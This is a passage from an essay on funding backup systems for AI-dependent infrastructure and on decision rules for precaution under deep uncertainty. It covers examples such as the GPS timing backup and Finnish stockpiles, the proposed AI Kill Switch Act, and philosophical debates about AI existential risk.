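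In December 2018 Congress passed the National Timing Resilience and Security Act, which required the Secretary of Transportation to have a land-based backup for GPS timing, designed to last twenty years, running within two. This requirement was "subject to the availability of appropriations". Congress funded a demonstration with $10 million and then another $5 million, according to GPS World's *$15M for GPS backup demo part of Congress' march to terrestrial PNT*. In March 2020 eleven companies demonstrated their systems at two sites. The US Department of Transportation's *National Timing Resilience and Security Act Roadmap to Implementation* (2021) came out a month after the two-year deadline and describes itself as "not an implementation plan".

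The department had also asked the wireless industry whether it would contribute. Companies knew that GPS was vulnerable, but the department found no clear sign that network providers would pay a subscription for a backup. Each could buy clocks that keep good time through a short disruption, and a company that paid for more protection would have higher costs than its rivals.

According to RNT Foundation's *DOT must establish a terrestrial backup for GPS* (2026), no administration has ever asked Congress for money to build the system, and the money Congress did provide went to studies and trials. An amendment submitted to the US House of Representatives (2026) in June still describes the system as "unimplemented". Companies have proposed ways to pay for a backup without an appropriation. RNT Foundation's *US Congress hearing on PNT* (2026) reports that one of them, NextNav, has offered to build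 one in return for radio spectrum worth $5 billion. The public would then give up spectrum worth 25 times the price quoted for eLoran, though the two systems would not do the same job.

Other countries have gone further. Britain, which stopped most of its eLoran service in 2015, now plans six transmitting stations and a National Timing Centre that does not depend on satellites, according to the ION Newsletter (2026). In late 2025 the government announced about £155 million for this and related work. A 2023 British estimate put the cost of a week without satellite navigation at £7.6 billion. South Korea has built an eLoran test service after repeated North Korean jamming, and China kept its Loran stations and added more in the west. The RNT Foundation reports a suggestion that Britain is moving faster because it is closer to Russian jamming, which has twice affected the defence minister's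 plane.

### Fall-backs that countries keep up

Finland keeps emergency stocks of grain, fuel and medical supplies, a policy with roots in its wartime shortages. Buyers of fuel and electricity pay for them through a levy, which goes into a fund outside the state budget. The levy on electricity has long been 0.013 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a household using 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays 65 cents. Together, the levies on fuel and electricity have raised about 40 million euros a year. In 2020 the agency that runs the system bought millions of euros' worth of masks that hospitals could not use, and its head resigned, but it already had stocks to draw on when the pandemic began.

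Switzerland has about nine million places in shelters, enough for its whole population. Since the 1960s the law has required property owners to build shelters or pay towards public ones, and for many years the contribution was 400 to 800 francs a place. Owners normally use their shelters as cellars and storerooms. In 2011 parliament nearly ended the requirement, but kept a lighter version after the Fukushima accident.

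In Norway and Sweden the fall-back is cash, which works when card networks fail. Since October 2024 Norwegian law has given customers a stronger right to pay with cash in shops, although only about 3 per cent of shop payments are made that way. Sweden has required its largest banks to provide cash withdrawals since 2021. Its central bank and the payments industry also set a target of July 2026 for enabling people to buy essentials by card while networks are down. Shops and banks bear most of the cost, so it does not appear in government budgets. The legal right to pay in cash will be of little use in an emergency if few people carry cash and few tills hold change.

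Pandemic preparedness has had less success in getting funded, even though pandemics are easier to remember than most threats. In 2022 the White House asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics and biological threats, and Congress did not provide it. The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad. By late 2024 donors had pledged a total of about $3 billion to the fund set up for this purpose, enough to cover less than four months of the estimated need.

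A society may pay for a fall-back and later stop maintaining it, as California did. In 2006, the state spent more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and masks because of concern about bird flu. In 2011, facing a large deficit, it stopped paying for their upkeep, which saved less than $6 million a year. The state no longer had the mobile hospitals when Covid-19 arrived.

### What the funded cases share

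| Fall-back | Remembered threat | Money outside the yearly budget | Legal duty | Everyday use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish stockpiles | Strong | Yes, a levy | Yes | Partly, as stocks rotate | Maintained |
| Swiss shelters | Strong, then fading | Yes, from owners | Yes | Yes | Maintained |
| Norwegian cash | Weak | Yes, from shops and banks | Yes | Yes, but shrinking | Maintained |
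| US backup for GPS | Weak | No | Only if Congress pays | No | Not built |
| US pandemic plan of 2022 | Strong | No | No | No | Not funded |
| Californian mobile hospitals | Strong, then fading | No | No | No | Built, then abandoned |

Remembering a threat helps societies start a fall-back, but the pandemic plan shows that memory alone does not secure the funding. The three fall-backs that survived are all backed by a legal duty and by funding that does not depend on a yearly vote.

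American nuclear waste is a hard test of that pattern. A 1982 law required the federal government to start taking spent fuel from power stations in 1998, and the stations paid 0.1 cent per kilowatt-hour towards a permanent store. The fund holds more than $40 billion, but the country has no store. A waste store is not a fall-back, but the project had both the legal duty and the levy and still failed. This was partly because of local opposition in Nevada, and partly because Congress had to release the money every year and stopped doing so. Finland's agency can spend from its fund without such a vote, so control over the money may matter more than the levy itself.

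These are a few selected cases, and a country that passes a levy for stockpiles probably already cared more about them, so the levy may reflect political commitment as much as it creates it.

### AI laws and backup systems

European finance has the clearest legal duty that applies to AI fall-backs. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to 21 types of financial firm since January 2025. Firms must run and test their computer systems to ensure their "resilience, continuity and availability", especially where critical functions depend on them (Jančiūtė, 2025, *Cybersecurity in the financial sector and the quantum-safe cryptography transition*). The act also requires continuity plans and a way out of contracts with important technology suppliers. A bank that buys an AI model to screen payments must therefore plan for losing it.

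The act makes every bank in the European Union bear the cost of a fall-back, so rivals cannot undercut a bank by going without one. It does not require the fall-back to work without AI, so a bank could plan to switch from one model to another. That would not have helped much during the overlapping outages of September 2026.

American lawmakers have concentrated on the ability to shut AI systems down. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to be able to stop a model running, cut off users and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the department could order them to take these steps.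 A company could appeal within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The bill mentions backups only once. When writing the rules, the department must consider a graduated set of measures, including moving an operation that depends on the AI to "a backup system or an earlier version", and whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. But it need not adopt any of them, and the bill neither requires anyone to own a backup nor provides money for one. Under an emergency order, the AI company would have to tell its customers, including any hospital with no other system, how the shutdown might affect them, as far as practicable.

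TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) says the bill raises concerns about continuity for businesses that depend on AI. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as in committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

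Most other AI rules contain even less. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 40 laws and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when the system may resume. Perez proposes a second layer of law for cases where the stop fails, including fall-backs that do not depend on AI.

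A sudden withdrawal has already happened. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access returned nineteen days later, on 1 July, a gap almost as long as the grid planners' blackout. The public model had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to rely on it. A similar order against a model that hospitals or grid operators had used for two years would do much more damage.

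### Who should pay

Scher's proposal, described earlier, would make AI developers pay for fall-backs, and they can spread the cost over all their customers. This works for keeping an older model ready but less well for control rooms, because a developer does not know how each customer operates and cannot train the customer's staff.

The European finance rules place the cost on users, who know their own operations. But users bear only part of the cost of a failure. Suppose that a private company with assets of 5 billion euros runs the grid and is legally liable for blackouts. A 2-day blackout would bankrupt it, as would a 20-day one. A fall-back that shortens the blackout from 20 days to 2 saves the country 180 billion euros but saves the shareholders nothing, so liability gives them no reason to pay for it. Compulsory insurance would help only if an insurer could cover so large a loss in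 full, which is doubtful.

The fairest arrangement is to take the 150 million for the control rooms from the 400 million the company saves, because the fall-back is part of the cost of using the system. It makes sense for taxpayers to fund a benefit that everyone shares, but if they pay while the company keeps the whole saving, the public subsidises the company's dependence on AI and AI control looks cheaper than it is. An alternative is a levy like Finland's. In a country that uses 80 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as Finland, the levy would be 0.19 cents per kilowatt-hour, or a little over 9 euros a year for a household using 5,000. That is 14 times the Finnish rate but still a small part of an electricity bill.

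There is very little evidence of what anyone spends on fall-backs for AI. What banks spend to comply with the European rules covers all their computer systems, so the AI share is hard to separate. Evidence on staffing is indirect. Rohde lists large companies that have linked AI to smaller workforces, including Amazon, whose chief executive said in 2025 that AI would reduce its corporate staff. But this does not show whether such firms are losing the people who could take over if the AI failed.

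For the grid, one approved budget would not make premise 3 false, because the controller might run for thirty years. Suppose that there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the fall-back is abolished in the budget. By the fourth year, the chance that it still exists is below the 97 per cent that deployment requires at the planners' worst estimate, and after thirty years it is about 74 per cent. The planners could reduce this danger by making the operator pay into a separate fund and by ending AI control if the payments stop. They would have to end it at once, while the staff still includes people who know how to run the grid by hand.

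## Choosing a rule for deciding under high stakes and deep uncertainty

A minister who accepts all three premises still needs a rule for deciding what to do. The grid planners can refuse AI control, deploy it without a fall-back, or deploy it and fund the control rooms as a fall-back. The table compares each option with refusal over one year, assuming that the fall-back always works.

| Option | Year without a failure | Year with a failure | Expected value at 1 in 100,000 | Expected value at 1 in 100 |
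|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy without a fall-back | +€400 million | −€199.6 billion | +€398 million | −€1.6 billion |
| Deploy with a fall-back | +€250 million | −€19.75 billion | +€250 million | +€50 million |

Ideally, one option would be best whatever the truth turned out to be, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a remark that such situations are "rare and uninteresting". The grid case comes close, because deployment with a fall-back has a higher expected value than refusal at every probability in the planners' range. But in a year when the controller fails, refusal is better by almost 20 billion euros. Much of the disagreement between the rules below arises because some compare expected values and others compare final outcomes.

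### Expected value

A planner who maximises expected value multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. The best argument for this rule is that a government using it for many separate decisions will do better on average than under any other rule. The calculation also includes the benefits lost by rejecting a technology.

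The main fault of maximizing expected value is that it requires probabilities the grid planners do not have. They could use the principle of indifference and treat all the possibilities as equally likely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Greg Bognar's argument that indifference combined with expected value makes precautionary rules unnecessary. But the planners can apply the principle in two ways, which lead to opposite decisions. Without a fall-back, an even spread over the range gives an expected loss of about 1 billion euros a year, as calculated earlier, so they should refuse. An even spread by order of magnitude gives about 290 million, so they should deploy. Treating either spread as known odds would commit what Sven Ove Hansson calls the "tuxedo fallacy", the mistake of treating an uncertain world as if it were a casino.

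Defenders of the rule reply that it can already include caution, because a euro matters more to people who have just lost a great deal. That is true, and it shows how easily the case for deploying without a fall-back fails. Even with the probability spread by order of magnitude, deploying without one is no longer worthwhile once a euro lost in a blackout counts as much as about 1.4 euros saved. With a fall-back, the planners do not have to settle how to weight losses or how to spread the probability. The expected gain is about 150 million euros a year on the even spread and 220 million on the spread by order of magnitude, so deploying with a fall-back is the best of the three options on both.

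### Maximin

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities, only a ranking of outcomes. For the grid, the worst outcome is 0 if the planner refuses AI control, −€19.75 billion if the planner accepts it with a fall-back, and −€199.6 billion if the planner accepts it without one. A planner who follows maximin therefore refuses AI control.

Maximin is flawed because it considers only the worst outcome of each option. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, even if the 5 has only a 1 in 100 chance. The result also depends on which outcomes the planners list, and their table leaves out blackouts under human control. If human operators could also cause a two-day blackout, the worst outcome of refusal would be −€20 billion, and maximin would favour deployment with a fall-back because it would save €250 million.

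The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited the rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Drawing on John Rawls, he held that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or knowledge of them is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
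4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Deploying the controller without a fall-back probably meets all four of Gardiner's conditions. A rich country can manage without 400 million euros a year, but many people would die in a 20-day blackout. With a fall-back, the third condition may not hold, because countries recover from two-day blackouts. Gardiner's version therefore supports rejecting the controller mainly when it has no fall-back.

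For frontier AI, the second condition is the hardest to meet. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases would not consider the gains minor, so two people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether the rule applies.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions describe an easy choice. A cheap precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe is the right choice under many rules, so the case gives little guidance for when precautions are expensive. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single principle does. Steel's objection matters more for policy, because governments rarely have precautions that are both cheap and certain to work.

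One might focus on the worst case out of ambiguity-aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, or out of risk-avoidance, which gives bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends risk-avoidance as the better basis for precaution. The grid example supports this view. If somebody proved that the yearly risk was exactly 1 in 100, the ambiguity would vanish, but the case for deploying without a fall-back would weaken.

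### Worst-case expected value

An option's worst-case expected value is the lowest expected value it has across all the probabilities that nobody can exclude, and this rule is to choose the option for which it is highest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three unseen sides. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. A cautious person deciding whether to bet would assume a chance of 4 in 6 if a star would lose them money, and 1 in 6 if it would win them money.

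For the grid, it is zero for refusal, minus 1.6 billion euros a year for deployment without a fall-back and plus 50 million for deployment with one. The planners should therefore deploy with the fall-back, and refuse if no fall-back is available. The best argument for the rule is that it uses the planners' knowledge that the risk is at most 1 in 100 without requiring them to estimate how likely each value in the range is.

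The weakness is that the decision depends entirely on one end of the range. If the highest credible risk were 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 100, deployment with a fall-back would have a worst-case value of minus 150 million, and the planners would refuse it. Anyone who can get a pessimistic figure into the official range can therefore block the project, and a developer can save it by getting that figure removed.

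### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Its defenders like that it counts forgone benefits as well as harm. These are the regrets for the grid, in expected value per year.

| Option | Regret if the risk is 1 in 100,000 | Regret if the risk is 1 in 100 |
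|---|---|---|
| Refuse | €398 million | €50 million |
| Deploy without a fall-back | 0 | €1.65 billion |
| Deploy with a fall-back | €148 million | 0 |

Deployment with a fall-back has the smallest maximum regret, at 148 million. If no fall-back is available, the planners should refuse.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating the illness aggressively, knowing only that the chance of illness lies within an interval. If aggressive treatment would neutralise the disease, minimax regret favours it when the midpoint of the interval is above the break-even probability. In a choice between refusing the controller and deploying it without a fall-back, the midpoint is about 1 in 200 and break-even is 1 in 500, so the planners refuse. The midpoint is also the average chance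 if probability is spread evenly over the interval. In this kind of two-way choice, minimax regret therefore gives the same answer as expected value with an even spread, although minimax regret is supposed to need no such assumption.

The rule has two other faults. Its result can change if the planners calculate regret from what actually happens instead of from expected values. The largest regret is then 400 million euros for refusal and 19.75 billion for deployment with a fall-back, so under the rule they should refuse. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. In an example of Hansson's, a lake may be dying and the authorities can add iron acetate, which harms animals. That harm counts as a loss of 5 points, and the death of the lake as a loss of 12.

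| Option | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The largest regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours treatment, while maximin favours doing nothing. A third option worth −12, 3 and −40 in the three cases would have a largest regret of 28, so nobody would choose it. But adding it raises the largest regret of treatment to 8 and leaves that of doing nothing at 7, so minimax regret now favours doing nothing.

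### The ruin argument

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argued in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that cost-benefit analysis should not be used for risks of ruin. Ruin is irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction or the collapse of the world's food supply. They wanted precaution to apply strictly, but only to ruin.

Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet with a 99 per cent chance of gaining 2 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of losing it all. The expected value rises by about 1 per cent a round. After 500 rounds, the average across many such gamblers is about 130 times the original stake, but more than 99 per cent of them have nothing. A civilisation is in the position of a single gambler, so the average is a poor guide to its likely outcome. If it repeatedly accepts a risk of ruin that never falls below some fixed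 level, ruin is eventually almost certain.

The argument does not settle the grid case, because a country survives even a 20-day blackout. It is much more relevant to an AI system that could permanently take control away from people. But ruin is eventually certain only if the risk stays above some floor. If a technology carried a 1 in 100 risk of ruin in its first year and the risk then halved every year, the total could never exceed 2 per cent, which may still be far too high. Refusal can also carry a risk of ruin, if the technology would have helped to prevent a pandemic. The argument therefore supports keeping the total risk of ruin low, which is less simple than refusing every technology that adds to it.

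### Steel's proportionality account

Steel treats the precautionary principle as a template: if an activity threatens a certain harm, and the evidence reaches a certain standard, then take a certain precaution. Users must specify the harm, the standard of evidence and the precaution, subject to two requirements. *Consistency* means that the same version of the principle must not also recommend against the precaution. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

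Suppose the planners adopt a version that requires a preventive measure whenever there is a credible mechanism by which a way of running the grid could cause a blackout of more than a week. A reliable fall-back passes the consistency test, and so does refusal if trained crews can restart a human-run grid within two days. Refusal gives up 400 million euros a year and the fall-back costs 150 million, so the fall-back is more efficient. If nobody will fund it, refusal is the remaining precaution.

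This account fits the argument for precautionary rejection well, because it makes the availability of a less burdensome precaution part of the rule. But its recommendation depends heavily on how the harm is worded. If the harm were a blackout of more than a day, human control could cause it too, and the same version would recommend against refusal. Steel advises people to set a safety target first and then use the least demanding standard of evidence that can be applied consistently, but he leaves them to choose the target.

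| Rule | If no fall-back is available | If a fall-back is available |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, even spread | Refuse | Deploy with it |
| Expected value, spread by order of magnitude | Deploy | Deploy with it |
| Maximin | Refuse | Refuse |
| Worst-case expected value | Refuse | Deploy with it |
| Minimax regret (expected values) | Refuse | Deploy with it |
| Ruin argument | No verdict | No verdict |
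| Proportionality (blackouts over a week) | Refuse | Deploy with it |

### When the precaution is also dangerous

Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid the precaution. For example, refusing the grid controller might leave an exhausted operator in charge during an emergency in which only a machine would have reacted in time, and nobody can prove that this will not happen.

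Cass Sunstein similarly criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle in 2005. Both regulating and not regulating carry risks, so a principle that requires action against every possible risk prohibits both and leaves officials with no permitted option.

Alan Randall replies that Sunstein criticizes a principle that any risk can trigger, whereas most versions require a severe one. Randall also denies that the dangers of acting and of not acting usually balance. He is right about the grid, because the worst credible result of human control is much milder than a 20-day blackout. He is less clearly right about an AI system that might prevent as many deaths as it might cause. The planners then have to compare two grave dangers, and calling one option the precaution does not help them do that.

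Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger it is meant to address. On this view, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, even if the antibiotics promote drug-resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this proposal because it doesn't justify ignoring serious side effects, and his consistency test is meant to take them into account.

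Sunstein later took a position close to Gardiner's, defending a limited form of maximin. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls it a bad rule for regulation in general but accepts that it can make sense when regulators cannot assign probabilities and the worst case is catastrophic. The rule is harder to justify when removing the danger is very expensive or means giving up very large gains. He also warns that some technologies offer an unknown chance of a miracle, the opposite of a worst case.

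### Peterson's impossibility result

Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that even a very weak form of precaution is incoherent. He considered a principle that people should prefer the safer of two options when both could lead to equally bad catastrophes and one is sufficiently more likely to do so. The principle ignores negligible probabilities. His argument also assumes that a large enough improvement in the other outcomes can make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe.

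No one can hold both the precautionary principle and the trade-off assumption, as a choice between two grid controllers shows. Controller A has a 1 in 10,000 risk of failing each year, and controller B has a 1 in 5,000 risk. If that difference is large enough to count, the precautionary principle favours A however much money B saves, but the trade-off assumption implies that B becomes acceptable at some level of savings.

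Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected in 2017 that Peterson's theorem rests on assumptions that defenders of precaution deny. The theorem holds only if people can compare likelihoods and weigh catastrophic outcomes against ordinary ones, but many defenders hold that no amount of savings can make up for mass deaths. Steel adds that any answer to how much extra risk would exactly offset a given gain is arbitrary.

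Stewart (2024) shows in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that the conflict remains under much weaker assumptions. People need not be able to compare every pair of likelihoods or values, and no gain has to offset a risk exactly. A contradiction follows if there is even one pair of options where the more dangerous one is acceptable and the difference in risk is large enough to matter. Boyer-Kassem's defence can therefore succeed only for someone who rejects every such trade. Few governments could do that, since they accept additional deaths when they raise a speed limit.

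Peterson's theorem is a problem for absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe. It does not affect worst-case expected value, under which a planner will accept more danger for a large enough benefit. Stewart suggests another way out, based on the work of Isaac Levi, which is to apply trade-offs and precaution one after the other:

1. Keep every option that has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the range.
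2. Choose among the remaining options with a more cautious rule, such as maximin.

If a fall-back is available, deploying without it is best when the risk is below 1 in 1,200, and deploying with it is best between 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 80. Refusal is best only above 1 in 80, which is outside the range, so the first step eliminates refusal. The second step then selects deployment with the fall-back. If no fall-back exists, deployment is best below 1 in 500 and refusal is best above it. Both options remain after the first step, and maximin then selects refusal. This procedure is closer than any of the single rules to the original argument, in which the lack of a fall-back is part of the reason to refuse.

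### Far-fetched catastrophes

Every option has some imaginable path to disaster, so a precautionary rule needs a way to exclude far-fetched ones. One method is to ignore any catastrophe whose probability is below a fixed threshold, such as one in a million. Steel argues that this cannot prevent paralysis, because the dangers of the precaution may also be above the threshold. Under deep uncertainty, nobody may even know whether a risk is above or below it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) finds the same difficulty in deciding which AI systems might be able to suffer. People disagree about which signs of consciousness count, how to weigh them and whether they apply to AI, so they cannot say with confidence that a system has crossed a probability threshold.

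David Resnik proposes a test of plausibility instead. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent, a close analogy or an explanation that fits established knowledge. A plausible threat can still be very improbable. A blackout caused by software shared by the automatic protection and the restart procedure would pass this test, because engineers can describe each step. A story in which the controller deliberately starts a war to protect its electricity supply would need much more support than the story itself provides.

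Dominitz and Manski replace the yes-or-no test with a scale. Each possibility gets a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1 for how fully the decision-maker accepts it as possible. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to 1. The planners would multiply each regret by its degree of membership before looking for the largest. Suppose they consider only the two ends of the risk range, have no fall-back available, and give the low end, 1 in 100,000, a degree of 1. Under this rule, they should refuse if they give the high end, 1 in 100, a degree above about 0.25.

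The method can also include failures that nobody has listed. Suppose the planners allow that some unknown mechanism could make the controller, even with its fall-back, up to 2 billion euros a year worse than refusal. Under membership-weighted regret, refusal becomes the better choice once that possibility's degree of membership exceeds about 1 in 8. The weakness is that nobody has a method for showing that the right figure is 1 in 8 rather than 1 in 20. Dominitz and Manski intend to find out whether decision-makers can supply such figures.

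No weight between 0 and 1 fully solves the problem if the claimed harm has no limit, because anyone can offset a lower weight by imagining a larger catastrophe. Requiring evidence of a mechanism for the harm works better, since imagining a larger catastrophe does not provide that evidence. The same requirement has to apply to the claimed dangers of rejecting a technology, which rules out most of Manson's examples. The requirement does not settle how to handle a catastrophe with a credible mechanism and a very small probability.

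### "Big bang, low bar"

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) applies this reasoning to AI. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms.

Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on how bad each kind of error would be. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so much worse. Criminal courts require strong proof of guilt because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be the worst error of all, so people who want to dismiss such a risk need a much stronger case than people who want to investigate it.

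Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. The comparison is loose, since an airliner carries a few hundred people and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. The limit would also be nearly impossible to meet as a condition for deployment. If the risk under a flawed safety case were 1 in 100, a developer would have to be at least 99.999 per cent certain that the case was sound to get the overall risk below 1 in 10 million.

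Price's principle is more convincing as a rule about which risks to investigate than as a rule about which technologies to refuse. Investigating a danger sacrifices little compared with refusing a technology, so research can be justified on much weaker evidence than a ban. His article gives strong grounds for taking the risk seriously but does not establish how much evidence refusal should require.

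Price considers the objection that tiny probabilities of enormous disasters would then rule out almost everything, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. He replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* challenges the basis for such claims, arguing that forecasters have no useful comparison class. Neither the extinction of animals nor the industrial revolution shows whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI.

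If that criticism is right, it undermines low estimates as much as high ones, and so it supports premise 2. It does not support premise 1, because being unable to estimate a risk is not evidence of danger. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* asks whether philosophers who confidently dismiss AI risk think that it is negligible, or that people should ignore it even though it is not. The first answer requires evidence that the risk has a low upper bound, and the second requires a decision rule that justifies ignoring it.

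### One AI release or all of them

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then lists four ways humanity could survive, all of which would have to fail for AI to destroy humanity. Scientific barriers could stop progress, people could ban the research, the AI's goals could keep it from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

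In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that for someone with no reason to favour any possibility, the probability of doom is higher than it first appears because of how the four barriers are related. He adds that any such estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about what the available actions would lead to and whether the list of possible states is complete. Gaps in the list push the estimate up, because including a missing way to survive would lower the probability of doom.

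The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts that the precautionary principle would lead governments to ban AI. The principle requires people to avoid a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm, but it doesn't specify whether to judge AI releases one at a time or all together. Suppose precaution applies above a risk of 1 in 1,000, and each new model adds a risk of 1 in 10,000. No single release reaches the threshold, but a hundred releases carry a combined risk of about 1 per cent. If governments judge releases one at a time, each goes ahead because its benefits are large and its added risk is small. Vredenburgh expects politicians to take this narrow view, as they have with climate change.

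The alternative is to wait for an accident that persuades the public to support a ban. She objects that a regulator who deliberately kept safety rules loose for this purpose would be using the victims as a means to an end. Some dangers also build up without a warning accident. Banks reduced their cash reserves for years before the 2008 financial crisis, and the system seemed sturdy until it reached a tipping point.

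Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want people to make use of accidents that happen anyway, not to cause them. On precaution, they argue that a regulator should count how this year's development makes next year's more likely and harder to reverse, and that a risk that keeps rising must eventually cross the threshold, even if nobody can tell exactly when. They accept that the politics are difficult, because a ban in Europe alone would do little while the United States and China continued.

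Their reply is right about what an ideal regulator would do, but a real one needs to know when to act. One solution is to set a ceiling on the combined risk of all releases over, say, ten years, and deduct each model's share from it. This fixes the scope in advance, but it works only if someone can estimate the shares. If nobody can, the regulator has to use an observable trigger, such as a capability threshold.

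### A duty under international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though scientists do not agree on how large that risk is. They base this duty partly on the precautionary principle, which they argue has become a general principle of international law and extends beyond the environment to any threat to human existence. They also base it on human rights law, which they argue requires states to protect life, including against threats that science has not confirmed.

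The second part is stronger because states have clearly accepted a duty to protect life. The first depends on a disputed claim about the law, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal scope is still debated. They also say that experts generally agree the risk of extinction is not zero. That is a low threshold, which many technologies meet, so the argument needs a plausibility test to avoid covering all of them.

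Even if the whole argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to regulate a technology, not to reject it. A state that required safety tests, incident reports and a means of shutting systems down could claim to have met that duty. The argument would matter most against a government that cited scientific uncertainty as its reason for doing nothing.

### Consent and fairness

All the calculations for the grid add up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. In a country of 5 million people, AI control would save 80 euros a person each year, and a 20-day blackout would cost 40,000 euros a person. If the operating company keeps the savings, its shareholders gain and everyone else carries nearly all the risk. Some of the losses would fall on patients who depend on electrical equipment at home, and no payment afterwards could compensate those who died.

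Simon Caney argues that the benefits of risking a climate catastrophe go almost entirely to those who take the risk, while the harm falls mainly on poor people who already lack basic protection. He concludes that when an action could plausibly violate human rights and an alternative would not, people must choose the alternative, however unlikely the violation. This argument gives precaution a firmer basis than a dislike of losses. But it settles a case only when a harmless alternative exists, and refusing a medical technology can also lead to deaths.

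Consent could make a risk fairer. Residents could vote on the grid controller after seeing the full range of estimates, and receive the savings on their bills. Requiring everyone to agree would not work, because a single person could block either the controller or its refusal. A majority vote is more practical, but it leaves out people in a neighbouring country whose grid would fail at the same time, and people not yet born. Catriona McKinnon's test for the people deciding is that they should not impose on future generations conditions that they could not agree to live under themselves.

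Frontier AI fits this pattern badly. A company in one country can release a model that exposes people everywhere to risk, most of whom had no vote on the release and own no shares in the company. Many of them may still benefit, and if the model were refused, others would be making that decision for them too. The exposure is most unfair where the people at risk receive little of the gain, cannot avoid the risk and could not be compensated. In those cases, a developer who points to a positive expected value for the world as a whole has not yet justified the risk to the people who would bear the loss.

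## Whether waiting teaches enough to be worth its cost

So far the grid planners have had to choose once, using what they know today. They could instead put off the decision for a year to study the controller. If the controller turns out to be safe, the country will have lost a year of savings, so waiting makes sense only if the planners are likely to learn something that would change their minds.

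### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land when development is permanent and nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its natural state. A planner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, so if better information is coming, preservation has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected value.

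Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It does not depend on a special fear of loss. Bad news is useful only to someone who can still act on it, and a planner who has taken an irreversible step cannot. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned this into the rule that investors should go ahead only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting.

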